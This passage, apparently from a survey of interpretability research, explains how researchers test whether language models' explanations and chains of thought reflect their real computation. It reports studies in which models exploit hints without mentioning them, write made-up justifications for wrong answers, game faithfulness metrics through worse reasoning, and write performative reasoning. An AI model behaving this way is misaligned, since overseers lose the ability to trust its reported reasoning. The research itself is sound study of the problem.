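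*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's size and how often its rewritten text changed its own prediction, so larger models may need fewer attempts. But the surviving explanations are reliable because of the check, not because of the model's self-knowledge. A model that proposed random edits could also pass after enough attempts. A successful edit shows that a certain change to the text changes the answer, but not that the model's description of its reasons depended on those reasons.

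### Removing and swapping activations

Deleting words cannot test the claim about Texas, because "Texas" does not appear in the question. Researchers have to change the activations instead.

The simplest intervention is ablation, in which the researcher sets an activation to zero, replaces it with its average over many prompts, or removes one direction from it, as in amnesic probing. The fall in the probability of "Austin" measures how much the model relied on the removed information, which could be about Texas or the grammar of the question.

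Activation patching is more specific because it replaces one value with another that the network really computed. A researcher could apply it to the capital question as follows:

1. Run the model on the question about Dallas and record its output.
2. Run it on the same question about Oakland, and save the activation at one layer and position.
3. Run the Dallas question again, overwrite the activation at that layer and position with the saved one, and let the remaining layers continue normally.

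Let d be the network's raw score for "Sacramento" minus its raw score for "Austin". The effect of the patch is

effect = (d_patched − d_Dallas) / (d_Oakland − d_Dallas)

An effect of 0 means the patch left d unchanged, and 1 means it moved d to its value for Oakland. If d is −4 for Dallas, 5 for Oakland and 2 after the patch, the effect is 6/9, or 0.67. Repeating the procedure at every layer and position shows where the difference between the two questions affects the answer.

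A whole activation contains much more than the name of a state. In a late layer, the Oakland activation probably already contains "Sacramento", so patching it in would change the answer even if California played no role. To test the step the model named, researchers need to swap only the state and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph can suggest which features to swap. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to build one. They train a substitute for the parts of the network that work within a single position, made of features of which only a small number are active at once. For a given prompt, they freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each attention head reads from each position, and add back whatever the substitute failed to reproduce as "error nodes". The direct effects of features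 on one another are then linear, and the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the strength

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active the source is, and w(s→t) is how much one unit of its activity adds to the target's input. The edges that lead into a feature add up exactly to its input, so the graph is an attribution for every internal feature as well as for the answer. A complete graph can have millions of edges. The researchers therefore prune it, which typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and costs about 20% of the behaviour explained.

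The sums are exact for the substitute network but not for the original. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the original, the graph's estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. When they disturbed both networks in the same way, the resulting changes were similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

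An attribution graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why a head attended to one position and not another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to the token after the letter B, but not to anything about 1945. The graph would not have supported an explanation that cited the year, even though further experiments suggested that the model marks the correct option internally. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

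The graph can also omit steps. One feature in the substitute can write to many later layers, so a process that takes several steps in the original can become a single step in the graph. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a version of the method with separate features for each layer found a path of seven Copenhagen features, while the standard version reduced this path to features in the first layer. A step missing from a graph therefore doesn't prove that a model's step-by-step explanation is wrong.

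### Swapping Texas for California

In the graph for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin". This is the expected path, but the graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas towards "Austin" that doesn't pass through Texas.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals, but hardly changed the features for saying a capital. Suppressing the features for saying a capital led the model to complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

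They then ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found features for California where the Texas ones had been. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones on the original Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe. The later stages of the network produced the capital of whichever state the researchers supplied, as we would expect if the model had used Texas to reach Austin. A model that said "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" would be describing a real part of its computation but leaving out the shortcut. The experiment does not measure how much of the original answer came from each path. Lindsey and colleagues also did not ask the model to explain itself, so the experiment cannot show whether its explanation would have changed to California along with its answer.

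*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports the same kind of swap on 50 two-step questions with newer Claude models. Its method finds a direction in the activations for each word the model might say, then swaps the amounts of two of these directions and leaves everything else unchanged. For a question about the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs", swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Swapping the unspoken middle step produced the matching new answer on 54% of questions for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

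The "ant" direction might have worked only because it already contained some of the answer "6". To check this, the researchers swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each kind of swap took effect. Swaps of the middle step took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth, so the model used the middle step before it had computed the answer.

Another experiment in this work shows that a model's report and its behaviour can depend on different representations. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped its internal directions for "Spanish" and "French". The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and "Victor Hugo" when asked for a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Its answer of "French" depended on its internal state, but was wrong about the information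 it used to continue the passage. Changing a model's answer to one question by intervening on a concept therefore does not show that the concept drives everything else the model does with the same text.

### NeuroFaith

*Did I Faithfully Say What I Thought?* (Bhan, Vittaut et al., 2025) introduces NeuroFaith, a method that combines reading and intervention to check written explanations. The model answers a question and then explains its answer. A second language model extracts the concepts named in the explanation, and the researchers look for those concepts in the activations that led to the answer.

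For two-step questions, the concept is the middle step. A model that answers "Sweden" to a question about the film *Persona* might explain that Ingmar Bergman directed it. The researchers decode activations from the positions and layers where the middle step should appear, and check whether the result supports "Bergman". When the models answered correctly, this procedure found the correct middle step only 48% to 65% of the time. A miss could mean that the model linked the film directly to the country or used some other route, or that the decoding failed to detect the director.

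Gemma models had identified the correct middle step in about 45% of the cases they answered incorrectly, so many failures occurred in the second step. Some models also had the correct middle step internally but named a different one in their explanation, though larger models did this less often. Explanations were generally more faithful when the answer was correct.

The two-step version only reads activations, but for text classification Bhan and colleagues also intervene. Suppose a model labels an article "business" and explains that it discusses company profits. The test then has four steps:

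1. Average the activations of texts that contain the concept, subtract the average for texts that don't, and call the result c.
2. Subtract a multiple of c from the activations for the article, h′ = h − λc, with λ between 0 and 1.
3. Measure the probability p of the model's original label at each value of λ, and fit the line p = β₀ + β₁λ.
4. Use the slope β₁ as the importance of the concept, or zero if the slope is not statistically significant at the 1% level.

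A clearly negative slope means that the label becomes less likely as the concept disappears. The method turns the results for all the concepts in an explanation into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers applied it to news articles from the AG News dataset and legal documents from Ledgar, and obtained these average scores:

| Model | News, correct label | News, wrong label | Legal, correct label | Legal, wrong label |
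|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.6% | 65.1% | 58.9% | 40.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.0% | 92.3% | 56.0% | 58.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74.0% | 72.4% | 53.0% | 31.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.6% | 84.1% | 94.8% | 84.4% |

Correct labels came with more faithful explanations in six of the eight comparisons. Larger models did not consistently give more faithful explanations, since the 27B Gemma scored lower than the 9B on both datasets. The unfaithful explanations often cited business concepts when the model had chosen the label "world", or world affairs when it had chosen "business". A reader could easily accept these explanations, because many articles about world affairs mention the economy.

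Bhan and colleagues next trained linear probes to recognise unfaithful explanations from the activations at the end of the explanation, using only clear cases with scores of exactly 0 or 1. The probes reached F1 scores of 61.1% to 74.5%. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that are flagged. These scores are modest, because a detector that flagged every explanation as unfaithful would have an F1 score of 67% for unfaithful explanations on a set with equal numbers of both kinds. The probes might also partly detect whether the answer was correct, since correct answers tend to have more faithful explanations.

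The probes found different directions for different tasks. In Gemma 2 27B, the directions for news and legal documents were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.49, where 1 means the same direction. The directions for legal documents and two-step questions were partly opposed, with a cosine similarity of −0.37. When the faithfulness direction was added to the Gemma models' activations as they explained their answers to two-step questions, 8% to 11% of the unfaithful explanations became faithful. So the probes may be useful for choosing which explanations to examine more closely, but not for certifying one as faithful.

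NeuroFaith checks whether an explanation matches the computation behind an answer, but not whether the explanation would change if the computation did. An explanation could therefore score highly even if it names the right concept only because that concept is the obvious one.

### When interventions mislead

Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel paths in almost every prompt they studied. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku reached "basketball" both through features specific to Jordan and through the word "sport", which promotes the names of sports. When two paths can substitute for each other, ablating only one may have little effect on the answer.

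The extreme case of redundancy is an output that is 1 if path A or path B is active, and 0 if neither is. When both are active, removing either one alone changes nothing, so single ablations give both an importance of zero. Removing both changes the output from 1 to 0. Shapley values give each path an importance of one half, because each adds 1 to the output when it is added first and 0 when it is added second. If a model explained its answer by citing A, a single ablation would wrongly suggest that A was irrelevant. Researchers can reduce this risk by removing suspected paths together, but they have to know which paths to suspect.

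An intervention can also create the effect it measures. The features in an attribution graph are never negative on a real prompt, but Lindsey and colleagues suppress a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value. They activated synonym features at six times their normal strength to make Claude 3.5 Haiku give a synonym where the prompt asked for an opposite, and the change began to work only at about four times. In the experiments with capitals, some swaps that used places other than US states also needed a stronger intervention. NeuroFaith has a related problem, because it subtracts the same amount of a concept from every text, however strongly the concept was present. On a text that barely contains the concept, the subtraction could push the model towards the opposite.

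A large intervention can make a network respond to a feature that ordinarily wouldn't affect its answer. Activations copied from another real prompt are safer, but a network with "Dallas" in its prompt and "California" in its activations is still in a state that the text alone would not produce. The evidence is better when a swap works at normal strength, random changes of the same size don't produce the same answer, and the new answer is specific. The change from Austin to Sacramento is convincing partly because a network that was merely damaged would be unlikely to output California's capital.

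How researchers intervene can also fix part of the result in advance. Lindsey and colleagues hold the features at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects before that layer must agree with the graph. They therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's final output, which the method does not fix.

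## Written reasoning: at which step does the text stop affecting the answer?

A model that explains an answer after giving it cannot have used the explanation to reach that answer. But it can use its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The network reads this text when it generates the answer, so the text can be part of the computation as well as a description of it. Researchers can test whether a step affects the answer by cutting, editing or replacing it, often without access to the model's activations.

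### Forcing an answer after each step

We can treat a chain of thought as an explanation chain with steps 1 to n, where each step is a sentence or a paragraph. Let p(k) be the probability that the model gives its final answer if it must answer right after step k. With no reasoning at all, this probability is p(0). The answer settles at the first step from which p stays within a small tolerance ε of its final value:

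K = min { k : |p(j) − p(n)| ≤ ε for every j from k to n }

Suppose a cinema has 12 rows of 18 seats, gives a quarter of its seats away and sells the rest for £8 each. Someone asks a model how much money the cinema takes, and the model writes eight steps of reasoning before answering £1,296. The probabilities below are invented.

| k | Step | p(k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no reasoning) | 0.05 |
| 1 | The free seats earn nothing, so count only the seats for sale. | 0.05 |
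| 2 | 12 × 18 = 216 seats. | 0.10 |
| 3 | A quarter of 216 is 54. | 0.20 |
| 4 | 216 − 54 = 162 seats for sale. | 0.60 |
| 5 | 162 × 8 = 1,296. | 0.97 |
| 6 | Check: 160 × 8 = 1,280 and 2 × 8 = 16, which makes 1,296. | 0.98 |
| 7 | The free seats add nothing to this. | 0.98 |
| 8 | The cinema takes £1,296. | 0.99 |

With ε set to 0.05, the answer settles at step 5, and cutting the last three steps would hardly affect it.

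Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran this test on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The model reasoned through eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The researchers cut each chain of thought after every sentence and checked how often the model still chose the same option. They summarised the results as the area above the curve, which is roughly the average of 1 − p(k) over the cut points. This area is about 0.51 in the cinema example, and in their results it ranged from 0.44 for algebra word problems to 0.02 for easy school science questions.

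The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. Without any reasoning, the model already got 82% to 96% of those science questions right, compared with 28% of the algebra problems, so it needed the reasoning less. Reasoning can also affect an answer without improving it. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, reasoning lowered accuracy by almost 5 percentage points, but truncating the reasoning had more effect than it did on four tasks where reasoning helped.

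### Mistakes, paraphrases and rows of dots

Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population have at least four. The researchers changed the 24% in the reasoning to 20% and let the model continue. It arrived at 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Inserting mistakes changed somewhat more answers than truncation did, and ranking the tasks by how often answers changed gave nearly the same order.

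When an inserted mistake doesn't change the answer, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may have ignored the text or may have read it and corrected the mistake. Suppose a researcher changes step 5 of the cinema example to "162 × 8 = 1,396" and the check in step 6 catches the error. The answer stays at £1,296, so the test counts this as evidence that the written reasoning didn't affect the answer, even though step 6 corrected it.

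*CRoS* (2026) shows that a model rewarded for its score on such tests can reach a higher score through worse reasoning. Models rewarded for changing their answers after an inserted mistake explored and corrected themselves less. Models rewarded for changing their answers after truncation wrote shorter and less informative reasoning. They therefore guessed more, and any cut was more likely to change the answer.

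Written reasoning might also help a model in ways that don't depend on what the sentences mean. Every extra token gives the network more computation, which it could use for work that never appears in the text. Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots of various lengths and found no gain in accuracy. The model's choice of words might also carry hidden information, but when they had another model paraphrase the reasoning without seeing the question, accuracy stayed almost the same. This is good evidence against both possibilities for that model, but newer models have had much more training in using long reasoning, so the results may not apply to them.

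### Letting the model continue from each step

Forced answers can miss the most important step. In the cinema example, p(k) is 0.05 both before and after step 1, because the model has not calculated anything yet. But step 1 rules out a likely mistake, charging for all 216 seats. To measure this kind of influence, researchers let the model finish its reasoning from step k many times and record v(k), the share of these continuations that end in the original answer. If v(0) is 0.70, v(1) is 0.90, and each later step adds at most 0.03, then step 1 is the most important step in the chain by this measure.

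Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied this idea to a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, which is a model trained to write long reasoning before it answers. They chose 10 difficult maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, and the researchers generated 100 continuations for each sentence they examined. They defined the importance of sentence i as

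importance(i) = D_KL[ p(answer | a different sentence in its place) ‖ p(answer | sentence i) ]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The comparison uses only replacement sentences that differ in meaning from the original, because a model often writes nearly the same sentence again.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four bits, which makes 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The model's chance of success fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 it proposed converting the number to decimal first, and its chance of success rose sharply. Forced answers did not show this rise at all, because the model had not yet done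 the conversion.

Across the 20 solutions, calculations ranked as most important when measured with forced answers, but planning and expressions of doubt, including those where the model backtracks, ranked highest when measured with resampling. Both results can be right, because a plan can determine which calculations follow, while the calculations produce the numerical answer.

Bogdan and colleagues also tested the links between steps by blocking all attention to one sentence and measuring how the predictions for each later sentence changed. In the binary problem, the sentence that introduced the recheck of "20 bits" affected two later sentences, one identifying the discrepancy and the other explaining it. This method comes close to testing whether a step in an explanation depends on the step it cites. But the results correlated only weakly with those from resampling (0.20 on average), and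 blocking attention puts the network in a state that doesn't normally occur.

Resampling can also underestimate a step's effect on the answer, because reasoning models often return to an idea a few sentences after it is removed. *Thought Branches* (2025) therefore measures how the answer changes when the sentence's content is absent from the whole chain of thought, and counts how many interventions it takes to keep that content out.

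Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used a simpler measure on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They define the advantage of a step as

A(k) = v(k) − v(k−1)

The advantages of all the steps add up to v(n) − v(0), so each one is that step's share of the reasoning's total effect. Du and colleagues estimated each v(k) from 50 continuations. If the true value is 0.5, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 0.07, for each estimate and about 0.10 for the difference between two. A chain of several hundred steps would therefore contain many jumps of 0.1 by chance, so the researchers modelled the sequence as a series of flat stretches and called a step consequential only if they were at least 95% confident that it had moved the level by more than 0.1.

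Consequential steps were fairly rare and hard to recognise by reading. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first time, this did not affect its chance of reaching its final answer. The second time, it found a wrong sign in the position of a point, and that chance rose from about 52% to 94%. Other language models, asked to identify the consequential steps from the text, did better than a simple baseline but scored well below the maximum that the noise in the estimates allowed. A critic trained for the purpose did much better on responses that ended in a wrong answer, but still did poorly on those that ended in a correct one.

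Du and colleagues also found that the 1.7-billion-parameter model was likely to reach the correct answer from the first step onwards in 61% of its responses with long-reasoning mode on, and in 24% with it off. They describe these problems as effectively solved before the response begins, which overstates the result, because a high v(0) means only that the model reliably succeeds when it is free to reason. In the cinema example, v(0) is 0.70 but p(0) is 0.05, so the model still needs the text to get the answer.

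### Does a step matter because of its meaning?

A sentence such as "Wait, let me check that" may lead a model to recalculate, so a step can affect the answer even if its meaning does not. A stricter test changes the step in a way that should produce one particular new answer, as the swap of Texas for California did.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, built puzzles from made-up words. A prompt lists facts of the form "the r of X is Y", and the model has to follow two to six of them in a row, writing down each intermediate word. The researchers replaced one of these words with another that leads, through other facts in the prompt, to a different final answer. Qwen3-4B then gave that answer in 88.2% of cases.

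Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also left the visible text unchanged and patched in the activations for the other word. This produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, versus 11.3% when they patched a random position. Most of the written steps therefore affected the answer through their content. They conclude that editing the text overstates how much the answer depends on the stated steps by about 11 points. Some of this gap may come from the patching itself, since patching the underlying fact in the prompt produced the predicted answer only 83% of the time.

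In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, patching a step produced the predicted answer less often as the puzzles got longer, falling from 68% of the time with two links to 30% with six. Editing the text had a larger effect than patching at every length. These puzzles force a model to look up one word after another, so the written steps are probably more useful here than in ordinary questions.

### Erasing a step from the model's weights

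Deleting the sentence "Dallas is in Texas" from a chain of thought does not stop a model from recalling that fact when it answers. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, changed the model instead of the text. They took one step at a time and trained the model to make that step less likely, updating only a part of each layer that seems to store facts. They then asked the original question again with no written reasoning. The score for step i is

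score(i) = p(answer | original model) − p(answer | model after unlearning step i)

A chain counts as faithful if unlearning at least one of its steps changes the answer. Across four small open models and four sets of questions, unlearning changed the answer for 22% to 71% of the testable questions, and inserted mistakes changed it for 16% to 65%. Unlearning usually changed the answer more often than mistakes did. For Llama-3-8B on difficult school science questions, the rates were 40% for unlearning and 16% for mistakes. Phi-3 showed the opposite pattern on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps, with 22% for unlearning and 50% for mistakes.

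The method depends on unlearning the step without damaging anything else. The altered models gave the same answers as before on about 95% to 99% of other questions from the same set, and their general-knowledge scores hardly changed. Tutek and colleagues found that the more thoroughly a model unlearned the steps, the more often its answer changed, with a correlation of 0.935. They take this as a sign that the reasoning is generally faithful. But more thorough unlearning might also do more damage elsewhere in the model, which could produce the same correlation, though their checks make this less likely.

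They treat their figures as a lower bound, because a model with two ways to reach an answer may still reach it after losing one. Human ratings of how well each step supported the answer had a correlation of only 0.15 with the scores, so they were little help in finding the important steps.

Unlearning complements truncation because it applies only to questions that the model answers the same way with and without written reasoning. For many of these questions, the model needed the information in at least one step, although a truncation test would suggest that the reasoning did not affect the answer. So a written step can describe knowledge that the answer depends on, even when writing the step did not change which answer the model chose.

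### Reading the answer before the model writes it

Researchers can also train probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations while it is still reasoning. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Theater* for two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, using activations up to any point in the text. Linear probes on one token performed near chance, so the researchers used probes that combine information from all the tokens so far. They compared these with forced answers and with another language model that read only the text and reported when the text indicated an answer.

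On MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly factual questions, the probes and forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start, long before the text reader could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how the accuracy of the probe and the text reader rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the factual questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions the probe could sometimes predict this model's answer before the text reader could.

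In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to choose the meaning of "New World Order". From the first step, the probe gave the model's final answer a probability of more than 90%. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative. In another example, about Python, the probe at first favoured the answer for an older version. At step 38 the model noted that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

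Changes of direction like this one were less than half as common in responses where the probe stayed above 90% throughout (0.020 per step, compared with 0.045), so they tend to reflect real uncertainty over a whole response. But the researchers found that shifts in the probe and changes of direction in the text weren't consistently timed relative to each other, so a particular "wait" may not mark the point where the model's answer changed internally.

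Text after the settling point can still be true. In the cinema example, p(k) barely moves after step 5, but step 6 is a correct check and might have changed the answer if step 5 had been wrong. Putting an error in step 5 would test whether step 6 corrects the answer. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning written after the conclusion is fixed can still be faithful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning left the answer unchanged mostly on questions where the model had a strong initial belief, while unfaithful reasoning was more common where that belief was weak. A flat p(k) is therefore a poor measure of unfaithfulness.

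It does count against certain claims. Suppose a model writes that it is unsure between B and C, but its forced answers and a well-calibrated probe both give 95% to B. The statement about its uncertainty is then probably ungrounded, even if everything it writes about B and C is accurate.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Editing the steps cannot reveal an influence that the model never wrote down. Researchers study such influences by adding one to the prompt. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023, summarised by Lanham and colleagues), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models worked examples that biased them towards a particular answer. The models followed the bias, but their reasoning justified the answer on other grounds and didn't mention the examples.

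In April 2025 Anthropic reported a similar test of two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A, or invented metadata that contains the answer. When a model had used the hint, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned it. Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39%. For a more troubling group of hints, which included a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

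Anthropic then trained a model in settings that rewarded it for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The model learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of the questions, but in most of these settings its written reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time. The reasoning often contained a made-up case for the wrong answer instead. Anthropic illustrates this with a question about which of four things increases cancer risk, where the hint points to fish and the written reasoning is a long argument for fish.

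An explanation can omit a cause without saying anything false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and applies the unlearning test to chains that the hint test had classed as unfaithful. Suppose a model chooses C after a hint and gives three true facts in favour of C, each of which made C more likely. The three claims could all be grounded, but the explanation would still be incomplete. The model chose a different answer to the same question without the hint, so the three facts were not enough to produce C. The hint test is therefore evidence that the stated reasons are not the whole explanation, but it doesn't show which of them are ungrounded. The argument for fish is worse because the stated case is wrong.

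Anthropic acknowledges that the hints were contrived and that the questions were easy enough for the models to answer without written reasoning. On a harder task, a model may be unable to use a hint without writing about it. When the hint is correct, a model that first got the question wrong may also get it right on a second attempt without using the hint, and then it has nothing to mention.

Newer models make the test harder to run. Recent Claude models still follow hints, but they follow wrong ones less often than models from early 2025 did, which leaves fewer cases to examine. Many models released in 2026 also show users only a summary of their reasoning, so a hint missing from the summary may have been mentioned in the full reasoning.

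### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unstated influences without planting any. They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where the correct answer is yes to one and no to the other. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no, which is correct because India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina is in the southern. When the researchers reversed the question, it answered no again in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these it argued that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents.

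A single pair of bad answers could be chance, so the researchers asked each question 10 times and counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. Accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points across the whole group of similar questions. The errors had to go in the same direction as that lean.

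| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% |

The figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from just two pairs. A model that answers both questions correctly passes the test however it reached its answers, so the figure does not mean that 99.96% of the model's reasoning is faithful. This version of Claude had a small reasoning budget, and for 27% of the questions, at least one of its 10 responses gave no clear yes or no. With a larger budget, it gave fewer unclear answers, made up more reasons, and had a slightly higher rate of unfaithful pairs.

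Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the models lean towards an answer first and then justify it, but they have not established this. Reversing a question might instead change which facts a model recalls, which might lead to the contradictory answers. In a typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs had inconsistent facts without a change of argument, which fits either explanation. In about 18%, the argument changed while the facts stayed the same, so a difference in recall cannot explain those pairs. Probes could also partly detect the lean in the activations before the reasoning began.

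The researchers found another kind of mismatch in competition mathematics. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ can be solved in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its thinking mode, found a solution for n = 1, tried a single set of values for n = 2, and then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for n ≥ 2. The final answer, n = 1, is correct, but the text contains no such examination. When the researchers gave the model this step in a separate conversation, it labeled the deduction invalid. If the model did examine the constraints, it did so without writing the work down, and a reader can't tell from the text alone whether that happened.

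## Asking "why" again: where definitions and reasons end

A user who doubts one step in a model's explanation can ask why that step holds, and then ask the same about the reply. In *What Good Is an Explanation?*, the philosopher Peter Lipton calls this the why regress. It almost always makes sense to ask why the answer to a why-question is so. For example, the moon always keeps the same face towards the earth because it takes as long to spin once as it does to complete an orbit. Most people cannot say why the two periods match, but they still understand why we see only one side of the moon.

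Lipton calls the regress of why-questions benign because an answer can explain something even if nobody can explain the answer. On the view he favours, explaining an event means giving information about its causes, and we can know that C caused E without knowing what caused C. The same applies to a model's self-explanation. Suppose tests confirmed that Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer ended in 5 because the model combined a 6 and a 9, and that its report depended on this step. The report would be grounded even if the model could not explain why 6 and 9 make 15.

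The question "why?" can also ask for either a reason to believe something or its cause. Lipton describes a computer adviser who tells you that your hard disc is badly fragmented. The adviser's word is a good reason to believe this, but it doesn't explain why the disc is fragmented. Similarly, the school method of addition is an excellent reason to believe that 36 and 59 make 95, but it doesn't describe how the model got that answer. If the user keeps asking why, a justification leads towards the rules of arithmetic, while a causal account leads towards the model's activations and eventually its training. Only the causal account is about the model's computation, so a tester has to establish which one the model is giving.

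### Definitions made of other words

Asking what a word means leads to a similar regress, because every definition uses further words. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) imagines someone with no language who must learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry leads only to other entries, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. A learner who already spoke another language might succeed, as cryptologists sometimes do with ancient scripts, by drawing on that language and on experience of the world. The symbol grounding problem is how words can get their meaning from something other than more words.

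Grounding in Harnad's sense connects words to the world, whereas a grounded claim in a self-explanation depends on the model's computation. A model's report that a feature for "red" affected its answer could be correct and depend on that feature, whether or not the model's word "red" is connected to the color.

Researchers have studied the circularity of dictionaries as a graph problem. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) draws an arrow from each word to every word whose definition uses it. It then repeatedly removes words that no definition uses, along with their own definitions, until only the "grounding kernel" is left. In a toy example from *Hierarchies in Dictionary Definition Space* (2009), "apple", "banana" and "tomato" are removed first, then "fruit", "red" and "yellow", and finally "color" and "edible". Six words remain, in three pairs: "good" and "bad", "dark"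 and "light", and "no" and "not". A reader who learns one word from each pair in some other way can work out all the other words from their definitions, and there are eight ways to choose those three words.

Real dictionaries are circular too. *Self reference in word definitions* (2011) found that they use loops of two to five words to define concepts that depend on one another. *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions* (2025) builds on an earlier proof that a set of words is enough to define all the others if and only if removing that set breaks every loop of definitions.

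Harnad's solution is to connect the most basic words to the senses. A learned detector picks out horses from the images they cast on the eye, and "horse" becomes the name of what it detects. Descriptions such as "a zebra is a horse with stripes" can then build on words that already have meaning. He proposed neural networks as a way to learn such detectors, and he did not count networks as symbol systems. His argument therefore doesn't apply directly to a language model's activations. It applies better to someone who has only the transcript of a conversation, because each definition the model gives leads only to more text. To find out whether a definition describes anything inside the model, that person has to look at the model's activations or at how the model uses the word.

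### Three ways for a chain to end

*Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) proves that any network of reasons must contain a claim that nothing else supports, a loop, or an infinite series of different claims. A real conversation is finite, so if a model has nothing new to offer, its explanation chain has either returned to an earlier claim or stopped at one. For a tester, it also matters whether there is any way to check the claim at which it stopped. This gives three possible endings, illustrated here with invented replies about the sum:

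- The chain repeats itself. The model says that the tens digit is 9 because the answer is 95, and that the answer is 95 because the tens digit is 9.
- The chain reaches a claim that researchers can test. The model says that it has memorised that 6 and 9 make 15.
- The chain reaches a claim that researchers cannot test. The model says that 95 simply felt right, and nothing it adds implies anything about its activations or behaviour.

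If a language model says that A produced B and B produced A, at least one of those statements is wrong, unless they describe different moments. Information in the model passes only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions to later ones, so no event in the computation can cause its own cause. The activations may still represent both A and B, so finding them with a probe would not reveal the mistake. By contrast, circular definitions can all be true, but they don't help someone who knows none of the words.

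*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when a language model paraphrases a text repeatedly, the output tends to end up alternating between two versions. It also found cycles in other tasks, such as polishing a text or translating it back and forth, and attributes them to each step being easy to reverse. This gives little ground to expect the same pattern when someone keeps asking "why?", because a reason is not a rewording of the claim it supports.

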